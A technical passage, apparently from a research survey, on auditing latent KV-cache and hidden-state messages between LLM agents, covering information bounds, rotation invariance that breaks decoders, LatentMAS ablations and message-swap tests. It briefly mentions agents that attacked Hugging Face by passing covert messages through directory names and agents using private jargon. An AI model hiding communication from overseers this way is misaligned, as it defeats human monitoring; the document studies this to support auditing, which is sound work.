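The receiver's output is conditionally independent of the sender's internal state, given the receiver's prompt and the message. Someone who knows the prompt and the message can't predict the output any better by learning what went on inside the sender. In this sense, the message's tokens are a complete account of what passed between the two agents.

The guarantee covers only the channel that the log records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed messages through directory names, so a log of their intended inputs and outputs would have missed them. A complete log can also be hard to understand if agents use private jargon, as they did in the Emergence worlds. But even then, an investigator knows that whatever influenced the receiver is somewhere in the logged words.

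*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) models a latent receiver in much the same way, as $\hat{A} = f(X, C, \varepsilon)$. The cache $C = \kappa(X, S)$, where $\kappa$ is the sender's computation, replaces the text. The output can now depend on $S$ in ways that don't appear in any text.

Suppose a sender reads a private record that either authorises a payment or forbids it, with equal odds, and in both cases writes "I have checked the record". A receiver that gets only this sentence must approve at the same rate in both cases, say half the time. Now suppose the sender also passes on its cache, and the receiver approves exactly the authorised payments. An auditor who has only the text would still put the probability of approval at one half, although it is either one or zero once the record's contents are known. Because the text is identical in every run, the auditor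 can't use it to explain why the receiver approved one payment and refused another. The parallel text from LatentMAS's debug mode could leave an auditor with the same problem.

If the log includes the cache, independence holds again, now in the form $\hat{A} \perp S \mid (X, C)$. To record the cache, an operator would have to copy it after the sender finishes building it and before the receiver takes it in. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses the same boundary for averaged embeddings, hidden states and caches, so the requirement doesn't depend on the channel's design.

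### Capacity and information

The usual explanation for why latent messages are hard to read is that they hold so much. Mutual information, written $I(h; y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $y$ reduces uncertainty about $h$. If $y$ is a single token sampled from a vocabulary of size $V$, then

$$I(h; y) \le H(y) \le \log_2 V$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the token before anyone sees it. A vocabulary of 32,768 tokens gives a limit of 15 bits, and one of 131,072 gives 17, which is the range that Liu uses. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Text would need about 3,900 tokens at 17 bits each to match it.

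But the storage figure doesn't measure information. Copying the vector into a 32-bit format doubles its size to 131,072 bits without adding any information. Even the $3^d$ values that Zou and colleagues count for one latent step can be told apart with only about 6,500 bits when $d$ is 4,096, about a tenth of the 16-bit storage.

The data-processing inequality gives a tighter limit on what matters to an auditor. It holds that no computation on a message can increase the information the message contains about its source. With the receiver's prompt fixed, the sender's private facts influence the message and the message influences the output, so

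$$I(S; \hat{A} \mid X) \le I(S; C \mid X) \le H(S \mid X)$$

In a test by Cheng and colleagues, the sender sees four invented names, each paired with an invented code word. The receiver must say which of the four names goes with a given word. Each of the eight strings has seven letters, so assuming a 26-letter alphabet, the private facts contain at most 263 bits. The receiver's answer is one of four options, so it can reveal at most two bits about them. These limits don't depend on how many dimensions the message has.

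An operator who has the prompts and the model's weights can recompute LatentMAS's messages. By the inequality, a message then gives that operator no additional information in the technical sense, however much memory it occupies, yet the operator still can't read it. The sender may have turned the facts into a form the receiver can use more easily, which is useful but doesn't add bits of information. High capacity therefore can't be the whole reason latent messages are hard to read.

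Auditors face the same limit, since a decoder can't recover more about the sender than the message contains. But the decoder and the receiver process the message separately, so the decoder may find a fact that the receiver ignored, or miss one that the receiver relied on. Auditors can tell these cases apart only by experimenting on the receiver.

### Coordinates without a fixed meaning

Each token has an arbitrary number in the model's vocabulary, but a published table links that number to text that people can read. No such table exists for the numbers in a hidden state, and in principle a developer could change all of them without changing the model's behaviour.

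Take a message of two numbers, and a receiver that multiplies the first by 3, subtracts the second, and approves an action if the result is positive. The message (2, 1) gives a score of 5, so the receiver approves. The message (−1, 2) gives −5, so it refuses. Now rotate every message by about 53 degrees, using the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

A rotation $R$ turns a message $m$ into $mR$. Replacing the receiver's weights $w = (3, -1)$ with $R^{\top}w = (2.6, 1.8)$ undoes the rotation. The scores can't change, because $mR\,R^{\top}w = mw$.

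| Receiver's decision | Original message | Rotated message | Score in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) | 5 |
| Refuse | (−1, 2) | (−2.2, 0.4) | −5 |

Suppose an auditor had found that a second number above 1.5 means "refuse" in the original system. In the rotated system, this rule gives the wrong answer for both messages, although the receiver makes the same decisions as before.

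Real models have this freedom too. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on a theorem that any rotation of the hidden states can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights without changing the output. The theorem holds because many models rescale vectors between layers with RMSNorm, which depends on a vector's length, and rotation doesn't change length. Some models instead use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out one direction, so an engineer must rewrite the network in an equivalent form before rotating the hidden states.

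A KV cache allows different changes. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that an engineer can rotate the stored values in each attention head, provided the output weights undo the rotation. For keys, the common rotary method of encoding word order allows only separate rotations of pairs of coordinates. For values, *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible matrix will do, so an engineer could make every stored value ten times larger and the output weights ten times smaller. An auditor would then see much larger numbers in the messages, although the model behaves exactly as before.

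*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws a general rule from cases like these. If a quantity changes when someone rewrites the model without changing what it computes, the quantity describes that way of writing the model rather than the model itself. The rotation example changes individual coordinates but preserves the lengths of messages and the angles between them. For the queries and keys inside attention, even lengths and angles can change, because a developer can stretch one and shrink the other to compensate.

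Some attribution scores fail it as well. Suppose an attention score is the product of a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3. A common way to rank the two weights is by gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as each weight changes. The gradient is 3 for the query weight and 2 for the key weight, so the query weight looks more important. If the query weight is doubled and the key weight is halved, the product is still 6, but the gradients become 1.5 and 4, which reverses the ranking. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes this point for full attention heads.

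Decoding is still possible while an operator runs one fixed set of weights, because the coordinates stay the same from run to run and an auditor can learn from examples what they indicate. Changing the weights can change the coordinates. *SliceGPT* and *GaugeQuant* both do this to make models more efficient to run, so routine compression could break an auditor's decoder while leaving the model's answers almost the same. Auditors therefore need to tie each decoder to an exact version of the model and retest it after every change.

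### How a relay mixes its sources

Suppose agent A passes its cache to B, and B passes its own to C. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the memory that agent $i$ passes on as

$$\mathcal{M}_i = \mathcal{M}_{i-1} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{prefill}} \oplus \mathcal{M}_{i,\text{reasoning}}$$

where $\oplus$ means placing one block after another. The first block comes from earlier agents, the second from agent $i$'s prompt and the third from its latent steps. If A processes 200 prompt tokens and 40 latent steps, it fills positions 1 to 240, and B starts at 241. A log of these boundaries would show correctly that B produced the entry at position 400.

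It wouldn't show where the content of that entry came from. B's latent steps attend to A's entries, so B's entries depend on A's. In a simplified example with one number per position, A's entry holds 4 and B's own input is 2. B's attention puts a weight of 0.75 on A's entry and 0.25 on its own, which gives $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 2 = 3.5$. The layer adds this to B's input, and the next layer computes B's key and value from the total, 5.5. If A's entry had held 0, the total would have been 2.5. A therefore contributed 3 of the 5.5 at B's position, and deleting A's entries before the cache reaches C wouldn't remove that contribution.

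Latent steps mix the sources more thoroughly than ordinary prompt tokens do. A prompt token's key and value in the first layer are computed from its embedding alone, so they can't depend on A. Any dependence starts in the second layer. The input to each latent step after the first is the output of a full pass through the model, so the keys and values B stores for those steps can depend on A in every layer.

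Measurements within a single model suggest that information from different tokens can mix substantially. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) examined BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. After the first layer, a token's own input contributed a median of 30.6 per cent to the hidden state at its position. The token was often still identifiable, even where other tokens had contributed more. So mixing doesn't necessarily erase the origin of a message. However, these figures come from an old model reading ordinary text and can't be carried over to a chain of latent agents.

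Written messages can mix sources too, because B's paragraph may repeat A's mistake. But if C receives only that paragraph, A can influence C only through words that an investigator can read. In LatentMAS, C receives A's entries as well as B's, so A can influence C both directly and through B. In the usual chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, the planner can influence the solver by four routes: directly, through the critic, through the refiner, or through both. Even tracing every route might not show how to divide the blame, because some results depend on two agents together and others would occur with either one alone.

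### What LatentMAS's preservation theorem proves

Zou and colleagues base their claim of lossless transfer on their Theorem 3.3, under which reading an earlier agent's cache is equivalent to processing that agent's outputs directly.

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, both procedures have the same inputs and weights, so they compute the same keys and values. If the two procedures agree up to some layer, the next layer has the same query, keys and values in both. Attention and the rest of the layer are fixed functions of these, so the results agree again. Repeating this up to the last layer gives identical hidden states.

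This equivalence is exact only if the sender and receiver are the same model and the arithmetic is exact, a condition that real hardware meets only approximately. The receiver must also process its prompt with the sender's entries already in place and number its positions accordingly. Zou and colleagues describe placing the sender's entries in front of a cache that the receiver already has. If the receiver's prompt entries were computed before the sender's were added, they would not reflect the sender's content, and so would differ from those in a full recomputation, where the prompt comes after the sender's output and attends to it.

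The "lossless" claim is also narrow. The theorem compares two ways of delivering the same sequence, and it applies equally to text. If an agent writes 100 tokens and hands over the cache for them, the receiver gets exactly what it would have got from the tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a latent message contains more than a written one, or that the channel improves performance. In a reproduction by *LatentLens* (2026), adding latent messages to an otherwise similar system lowered average accuracy from 79.16 to 72.92 per cent with Qwen3-4B.

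The theorem is useful for record-keeping, though, because it implies that an operator who stores the prompts and the latent vectors can rebuild the much larger cache later. The vectors for forty steps, at 4,096 16-bit numbers per step, take up about a third of a megabyte per agent.

### Recovering shared and private thoughts

A second theorem is more ambitious, because it concerns what an observer could recover from agents' hidden states. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, assume that a set of underlying variables $Z$, which they call thoughts, generates the states of all the agents:

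$$H = f(Z)$$

Here $H$ is the agents' hidden states joined into one long vector, and $f$ is unknown. A thought counts as shared between two agents if it affects both of their states, and as private if it affects only one. In the paper's example, two agents choose how to get to an airport. One picks a car because of luggage and speed, and the other picks a train because of speed and punctuality, so speed is the shared thought.

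The theorem assumes that the function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so that different thoughts always produce different states. It also assumes that the data vary enough to reveal which thoughts affect which parts of the states. Finally, the observer must find a model that reproduces the distribution of the states exactly and uses no more links between thoughts and states than the true model does.

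The last requirement deals with the problem that rotation created. The airport example has four links, counting one each time a thought affects an agent. If an observer's model replaces "speed" with "speed plus luggage", the second agent's state has to depend on luggage too, so that the model can subtract luggage to recover the speed. This adds a fifth link, so the requirement rules the model out.

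Zheng and colleagues claim that, under these assumptions, an observer can separate the thoughts that two agents share from the ones they don't, separate each agent's private thoughts from everything that affects the other agent, and recover which agents hold which thoughts. These results hold only up to a reordering, so the observer gets unnamed variables and must still work out what each one represents, such as speed. Two thoughts that the same agents share can also remain blended, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that recovering every variable is impossible under their assumptions.

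The second result looks too strong as stated. A model could replace "luggage" with "luggage plus speed". The first agent's state already depends on both, so the model can subtract the speed without adding a link, and the total stays at four. This model meets the requirement as well as the true one does, yet its "private" variable contains the shared thought. An auditor who relied on the second result could mistake a shared thought for a private one.

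Zheng and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, which they made by passing random variables through a random invertible function. A network trained with a penalty on links separated the shared variables from the private ones, and a network trained without the penalty did not. In larger tests with up to 1,024 dimensions, their method recovered most of the variables. These results support the method on data built to satisfy its main assumption. Nobody knows whether a language model's hidden states come from a set of distinct thoughts through an invertible function, and the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

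The paper's experiments on real language models measured accuracy on tasks. With Qwen3-1.7B, three agents that received the extracted variables solved 93 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.8 per cent for a rival method that fine-tunes the agents. The higher score may make the system worth using, but it can't confirm that the network found the language model's true thoughts, because those aren't available for comparison. Extracting the variables also requires many examples and access to every agent's hidden states, whereas an investigator may have a single failed run.

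Even if every assumption held, the theorem wouldn't show whether one agent got an idea from another. Two agents that read the same question may both take speed into account without communicating, and speed would correctly count as shared under the theorem. To find out whether the idea was passed on, an investigator has to change the messages between the agents and see whether the receiver's behaviour changes.

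## Removing the channel while keeping everything else

The simplest way to investigate latent messages is to delete them. In this kind of experiment, called an ablation, researchers run a system twice, once complete and once with a single part missing, and compare the results. If the system does just as well without its latent messages, nobody needs to decode them to explain the result.

It is hard to delete the agents' messages without changing anything else. The headline gain for LatentMAS comes from comparing it with a single model, which also changes the prompts and the amount of computation. Emptying the final agent's cache removes the earlier agents' prompts along with the messages.

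### A ladder of conditions

*LatentLens* reran LatentMAS on seven benchmarks and used five conditions to separate these factors. The team is the usual chain of planner, critic and refiner, followed by a final agent, the judger, that writes the answer.

- **Single:** one model answers the question without a role.
- **Judger-Only:** the final agent answers alone, using its own role prompt.
- **Scaffold-Only:** the final agent also receives the cache entries for the earlier agents' prompts, but those agents take no latent steps.
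- **LatentMAS:** each earlier agent adds 20 latent steps to the cache.
- **TextMAS:** the earlier agents write ordinary messages instead. This condition serves as a reference.

The comparison between Scaffold-Only and LatentMAS matters most to an auditor. In Scaffold-Only, everything in the final agent's cache corresponds to text that a person can read, so the comparison measures the effect of adding the unreadable part.

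An auditor who sets the number of latent steps to zero removes more than the messages, because the LatentMAS software then discards the earlier agents' entire cache, which leaves Judger-Only. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy rises from 76.5 per cent at zero steps to 79.5 per cent at one step. Scaffold-Only scores 79.2 per cent with no latent steps, so nearly all of the three-point gain comes from the prompts, not the first latent step.

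The benchmarks are GSM8K (school arithmetic), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical licensing questions), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), and MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (short Python programs). The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over all seven.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 77.06 | 79.14 | 82.22 |
| Judger-Only | 76.51 | 79.05 | 81.94 |
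| Scaffold-Only | 79.16 | 81.64 | 84.35 |
| LatentMAS, 20 steps | 72.92 | 64.20 | 56.92 |
| TextMAS | 80.56 | 82.99 | 85.67 |

Adding the earlier agents' prompts raises accuracy by two to three points, even though the final agent never sees those agents' output. This may be because each prompt includes a copy of the question, so the final agent reads it several times. Adding the latent steps then lowers accuracy by about 6 points on the smallest model, 17 on the middle one and 27 on the largest.

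Text messages add only 1.3 to 1.4 points to the Scaffold-Only score. In all seven benchmarks the final agent receives the full question, so it can usually answer without help, and even a good channel can improve the score only slightly. These results therefore can't rule out that a latent channel would be useful on tasks where the sender has information the receiver lacks.

### Net effects

The difference between two accuracies is a net figure. Suppose that, out of $n$ questions, the system gets $b$ right only with the messages and $c$ right only without them. Then the channel's measured effect is

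$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 1,217 of 1,319 questions correctly with latent messages and 1,214 in the Scaffold-Only condition. These totals alone aren't enough to tell whether the messages made almost no difference or corrected 100 answers and made 97 others wrong.

*LatentLens* uses McNemar's test to check whether $b$ and $c$ are further apart than chance would explain. After a correction for running several tests, the losses were significant on four of the seven benchmarks for each of the 4B and 8B models, and on all seven for the 14B model. The 4B model's eight-point loss on GPQA wasn't significant, because GPQA has only 198 questions.

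The main comparisons use one random seed, and the models sample their output, so small differences deserve little weight. In one control, the 4B model received vectors of zeros in place of latent messages and solved ten more HumanEval+ problems out of 164 than it did in Scaffold-Only. The zeros carried no message content, so the gain was probably due to chance. For the same reason, rerunning a failed case once without the messages proves little. An investigator would need to run the case many times both with and without them and compare how often each version fails.

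### What went wrong on code

The two programming benchmarks account for about two thirds of the 4B model's average loss and about four fifths of the 8B model's. They contain only 542 of the 5,907 questions, but the average weights each benchmark equally. On the other five benchmarks, the average loss is 2.9 points for the 4B model and 4.5 for the 8B model.

Most of the extra failures were answers that contained no usable program. For the 8B model on MBPP+, answers with missing code or syntax errors rose from 35 to 207 out of 378 when the latent messages were present, while programs that ran and failed rose only from 62 to 71. *LatentLens* suggests that code is especially sensitive to disruption because it has to run, whereas the other benchmarks need only a final answer in a box.

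That probably isn't the whole explanation for this model. Among the answers with valid syntax, 82 per cent passed the tests in Scaffold-Only and 58 per cent with latent messages. The two sets of valid answers may cover different mixes of problems, but the channel may also have made the programs worse. On HumanEval+ the fall was much smaller, from 91 to 83 per cent.

If ablating the channel has a large effect, an auditor can conclude that the channel changed the output, but not that one agent gave another bad advice. A message with no intelligible content could also have a large effect by disrupting the format of the answer.

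### A poor fit between output and input

Part of the damage seems to come from $W_a$, the matrix that converts hidden states into input vectors. How well it can work depends on whether the model's input and output embeddings are tied. Models with tied embeddings use the same table for both, so $W_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{out}}$. The best conversion then leaves the vector unchanged, and $W_a$ is almost exactly the identity matrix. Models with untied embeddings use two separate tables.

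With untied embeddings, a single matrix has to turn every row of the output table into the matching row of the input table. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the vectors have dimensions, so an exact solution usually doesn't exist. The least-squares method still returns the best available matrix, but the best may be poor. *LatentLens* measures the remaining error as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{out}}W_a - W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F}$$

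where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A perfect conversion scores 0, and a matrix of zeros scores 1. Qwen3-4B, which is tied, scores about 0.0000001. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which are untied, both score 0.919. Squaring that figure gives 0.845, so the matrix accounts for only about 16 per cent of the input table's squared size.

The software then rescales each converted vector to the average length of a real input embedding:

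$$r_t = \alpha\,\frac{h_t W_a}{\lVert h_t W_a\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is that average length. The rescaling keeps the vector from being too large or too small, but it also means a vector pointing in the wrong direction enters the model at full strength.

To test this explanation, the experimenters removed $W_a$ and kept the rescaling. The 8B model's mean accuracy rose from 64.20 to 81.47 per cent, almost level with Scaffold-Only. The 4B model's accuracy barely changed, from 72.92 to 73.69 per cent. Since the tied and untied models also differ in size and other respects, the change within the 8B model is better evidence than the contrast between the two models.

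#### Zeros and noise

Removing the matrix stops the harm in the 8B model but doesn't show that the repaired messages are useful. The experimenters also replaced the vectors in saved runs with other things, keeping the same number of cache positions. The "noise" replacement consists of random vectors of the original length.

| What the latent positions hold | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary latent vectors | 72.92 | 64.20 |
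| The vectors without $W_a$ | 73.69 | 81.47 |
| Zeros | 78.93 | 82.59 |
| Noise, converted by $W_a$ | 42.44 | 76.54 |
| Noise, inserted directly | 43.18 | 81.43 |

Without the matrix, the 8B model scores about the same whether the positions hold its own latent vectors, random noise or zeros. An auditor would have no reason to decode such a channel to explain overall accuracy on these benchmarks.

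The 4B model reacts very differently. With noise, its accuracy on ARC-Easy falls from 97 per cent to about 25, roughly the level of guessing, but it still scores 88 per cent on GSM8K. The contents of the latent positions therefore affect this model, more on some tasks than on others. Its real latent vectors lower its accuracy far less than noise does, and zeros lower it even less.

In the 4B model, the damage also grows with the number of latent steps. Mean accuracy falls from 79.45 per cent at one step to 72.92 at 20 and 64.29 at 80, and by a similar amount without $W_a$. *LatentLens* proposes, based partly on probes, that later vectors contain less about the question but keep the length of a normal input, so they become more like noise. This fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because nobody measured the information added at each step.

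### A second look at the matrix

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests the same matrix on three reasoning benchmarks. Replacing it with the identity caused no statistically significant loss on any of them. (The paper calls the matrix "trained", although LatentMAS involves no training.) This result would be unsurprising on a tied model, where the matrix is already nearly the identity. It also doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good, particularly on a small benchmark.

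The same paper removed the transfer between agents entirely. On mathematics and science, the system then did as well as the full version or better. On code, however, latent collaboration beat the single-agent baselines. Text messages did substantially better still but took much longer. Even on code, a random matrix with the same spectrum, which stretches vectors by the same factors but in different directions, did better than the calculated one, so the gain probably did not depend on the specific conversion that LatentMAS uses.

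Both studies find that the matrix adds little or nothing and that text works better than latent messages for programming. Their results differ on whether latent messages help with code at all. A baseline without the earlier agents' prompts could explain some of the apparent benefit in the workshop paper, but it can't explain the whole difference, because in *LatentLens* the latent system scores well below even a single model on code.

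### Why the reported gains differ

Zou and colleagues report gains from LatentMAS on most of the same benchmarks. The table compares their Qwen3-8B accuracies ("original") with those from *LatentLens* ("rerun").

| Benchmark | Single, original | Single, rerun | LatentMAS, original | LatentMAS, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 92.3 |
| GPQA | 39.9 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
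| MedQA | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 66.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 95.6 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| MBPP+ | 64.8 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 26.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 74.4 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 29.9 |
| Mean | 71.4 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 64.2 |

The single model did much better in the rerun, scoring 75.3 per cent on MedQA, exactly what LatentMAS scored in the original. One likely reason is that Zou and colleagues limited output to 4,096 tokens for MedQA and the programming tasks, while the rerun allowed 8,192. Their single model averaged 2,098 tokens per MedQA question, so some of its answers were probably cut off before reaching a conclusion. LatentMAS averaged 1,555 and would have lost fewer answers this way. Some of its reported advantage may therefore come from finishing within the limit rather than from better reasoning. The original and rerun baselines also agree more closely on the two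 ARC benchmarks, where answers are short, which fits this explanation. A direct test would change only the output limit.

The original LatentMAS mean is only 1.3 points above the stronger single-model baseline, and it is 1.2 points below Scaffold-Only. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from two laboratories, but it suggests that the original gains can be explained without a useful channel.

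The settings also differ. Zou and colleagues tuned theirs and averaged three runs, while the main comparison in *LatentLens* fixes the number of latent steps at 20. However, tuning the step count wouldn't have put the rerun ahead of Scaffold-Only. Even with the best of its five step counts chosen separately for each benchmark after seeing the scores, the 8B model averages 81.3 per cent, which is slightly lower.

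Without $W_a$, the rerun scored 75.1 per cent on MBPP+ and 81.7 per cent on HumanEval+, close to the original LatentMAS figures, so neither output limits nor tuning can explain the collapse on code. Perhaps the original runs applied the matrix differently, or left it out on some tasks. However, Zou and colleagues say the matrix raised accuracy in all three of their tests of it.

The results for Qwen3-14B are even harder to reconcile. In the original tests, accuracy peaked between 40 and 80 latent steps. Over the same range, the rerun's mean accuracy fell from 28 to 7 per cent, and at 80 steps the model answered only one of 198 GPQA questions correctly. Guessing among four options would get about 50 right, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. A gap this large points to a difference in software or setup rather than chance. The rerun reproduced its own scores exactly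 from saved states, which supports its ablations but can't show that its version of LatentMAS matches the original.

Zou and colleagues ran two ablations on the 8B model. Accuracy on MedQA fell from 75.3 to 65.9 per cent when agents reasoned in latent steps but communicated in text, and to 71.2 per cent when they reasoned in text but passed on their caches. In the first ablation, each agent passed on only the last 128 tokens of its text, a severe handicap; the ordinary text system scored 75.0 per cent. Neither ablation removed the messages while keeping the prompts, so neither measures what the channel contributes.

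Zou and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to either critique. Adding a Scaffold-Only condition to their original code, with the same output limit for every condition, would probably settle most of the dispute over LatentMAS. Systems that train the receiver, such as Interlat, need a more careful test. A receiver trained to work with messages may do badly without one only because the empty input is unfamiliar. This would make the channel look more informative than it was.

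## Swapping the hidden message for another one

Swapping the message instead of removing it avoids giving the receiver an unfamiliar empty input. The experimenter leaves the receiver, its prompt and its settings unchanged, and delivers a message that the same sender produced for a different question. This mismatched message still has the usual format and range of numbers. The pairing effect is the receiver's accuracy with the right message minus its accuracy with a mismatched one. If the effect is zero, the receiver gains no accuracy on average from getting the message that belongs to its question.

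### Signalling and listening

The test comes from research on agents that learn to communicate by trial and error. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two requirements for communication: positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where those messages change what another agent does. Most measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

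Lowe and colleagues showed that an agent's messages can reveal its actions even when the other agent learns nothing from them. Two agents played a game in which their payoffs depended on the actions they chose, with a new payoff table each round. Before acting, they sent each other symbols. After training, each agent's symbol was related to the action it then took. In the smallest games, this link scored 0.202, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every symbol with a random one before it arrived. The symbols received could no longer inform anyone, yet the link between the symbols sent and the actions still scored 0.198. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol, so the two became related as a by-product. When separate networks made the two choices, the score fell to 0.028.

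Latent messages almost always show signalling, because a language model's hidden states depend on whatever the model has just read. Recovering a plan from a message therefore doesn't show that the receiver used the plan.

Lowe and colleagues tested whether agents were listening by replacing the message with every possible symbol in turn, holding the rest of the game fixed, and measuring how much the other agent's choice of action changed. The choice barely changed in 89.3 per cent of the smallest games and 99.9 per cent of the largest. They also warned that setting messages to zero can make a neural network fail even if the messages contain nothing useful. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* adds that a channel gives a network extra capacity, which may help agents learn even if they never communicate through it.

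Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the same comparison into a formula. Write $m$ for the message, $s$ for everything else the receiver has, and $a$ for its action. The influence of the message is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a \mid m, s)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{m'} p(a \mid m', s)\,p(m' \mid s)\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the sum averages over the messages $m'$ that the sender might have sent. Suppose a receiver approves a payment with probability 0.9 after the actual message and 0.5 on average over the alternatives. The influence is then about 0.53 bits. If both figures were 0.5, it would be zero.

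The comparison works only if $s$ includes the receiver's memory of earlier steps, since otherwise an earlier message could explain the difference. Jaques and colleagues also found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps, so an average over a whole run can look small even when a few messages determined the result.

### Four messages and five measures

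*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, published in July 2026, adapts these ideas to language models and applies them to LatentMAS. The receiver answers each test question under four settings:

- **No message.**
- **Other-example message:** the sender produced it for a different question in the same test, and it has roughly the right length. Each question gets four of these, and the results are averaged.
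- **Self-generated message:** the receiver produces it for the current question, through the same channel and with the same amount of computation.
- **Current-example message:** the ordinary message from the sender.

Five measures follow from these settings.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message, and whether the sender's own answer was correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none |
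| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with another example's |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message and with another example's |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message and with a self-generated one |

Content-attributable gain is another name for the pairing effect. The published results cover every measure except signalling. Listening and influence concern the probabilities the receiver assigns to possible tokens, especially the first token of its output. These probabilities can shift a good deal without changing the final answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose in some runs where the first-token probabilities hardly moved.

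Write $U$ for accuracy under each setting. Then

$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The left side is the overall effect of having the channel. It equals the effect of receiving another example's message plus the pairing effect. The identity holds by arithmetic, because $U_{\text{other}}$ cancels out, so it isn't itself a finding. But separating the two effects can reveal when they offset each other in the total.

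On GSM8K, messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.00 point overall, which breaks down as

$$-1.00 = -6.17 + 5.17$$

A message about the wrong problem cost the receiver 6.17 points, and getting the right message instead recovered 5.17 of them. Someone who only removed the channel would have seen a difference of one point and might have concluded that the messages did nothing. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were

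$$+1.67 = +3.96 - 2.29$$

so the larger model did slightly better with messages about the wrong problem than with its own.

The samples are small. The 4B model attempted 100 problems in each of three runs, and the 8B model attempted 60 in each of two. The overall effect is three fewer correct answers out of 300 for the 4B model and two more out of 120 for the 8B model. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for both parts of the 4B result exclude zero, but the paper does not report this for the 8B model, where the pairing effect amounts to fewer than three answers. The apparent reversal between the two models may therefore be due to chance.

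On MATH-500, messages raised the 4B model's accuracy by 15.00 points, of which 6.67 came from the pairing effect (interval 0.42 to 12.50). The 8B model gained 10.00 points, but only 1.88 came from pairing, and the interval for that effect includes zero. The sets contained 60 and 40 problems, each run once. By the paper's standard, an effect is negligible if its whole interval lies within one point of zero. None of the pairing effects plotted for GSM8K and MATH-500 meets that standard, so the results don't show that the content was useless either.

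### Comparing the sender's message with the receiver's own

The right message may help only because it contains extra processing of the question that the receiver could have done itself. Comparing it with a message the receiver generated itself tests this. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, though the interval for the difference includes zero. Content about the right problem was useful, but there is no evidence that it had to come from another agent.

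On MATH-500, the 8B model scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00). It also scored 10.00 points higher than with no message, so its own message about the right problem did not improve its score, while a message about a wrong problem raised it by 8.13 points. This pattern is hard to attribute to another agent's ideas, especially since every agent in LatentMAS runs the same model with a different role prompt. Ten points on 40 problems is four answers, so the result needs repeating before anyone bases an explanation on it.

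The comparison helps assign blame. If the receiver would have produced an equally misleading message for itself, correcting only the sender may not prevent the next failure.

### A task that needs the sender's facts

A pairing effect near zero is hard to interpret when the receiver can solve the problem alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore used their task with invented names and code words, in which only the sender sees the pairs and a guess is right 25 per cent of the time. They first checked that the receivers could do the task by putting the facts in their prompts as text, and every model scored at least 98 per cent.

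Several replacements for the cache separate the possible effects. A mismatched cache comes from another example in the same batch of 20. An answer-irrelevant cache comes from a sender that read a list in the same format but without the information needed to answer the query. A zeroed cache has the same size and shape as the original but contains only zeros.

The test covered LatentMAS and two other channels, KVComm and Cache-to-Cache. KVComm passes on the cache from only some of the model's layers, in this case 11 of 36. Cache-to-Cache connected Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. Each percentage below covers three runs of 500 examples each.

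| Channel and receiver | Right message | Answer-irrelevant | Mismatched | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 22.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 9.3 |
| LatentMAS, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
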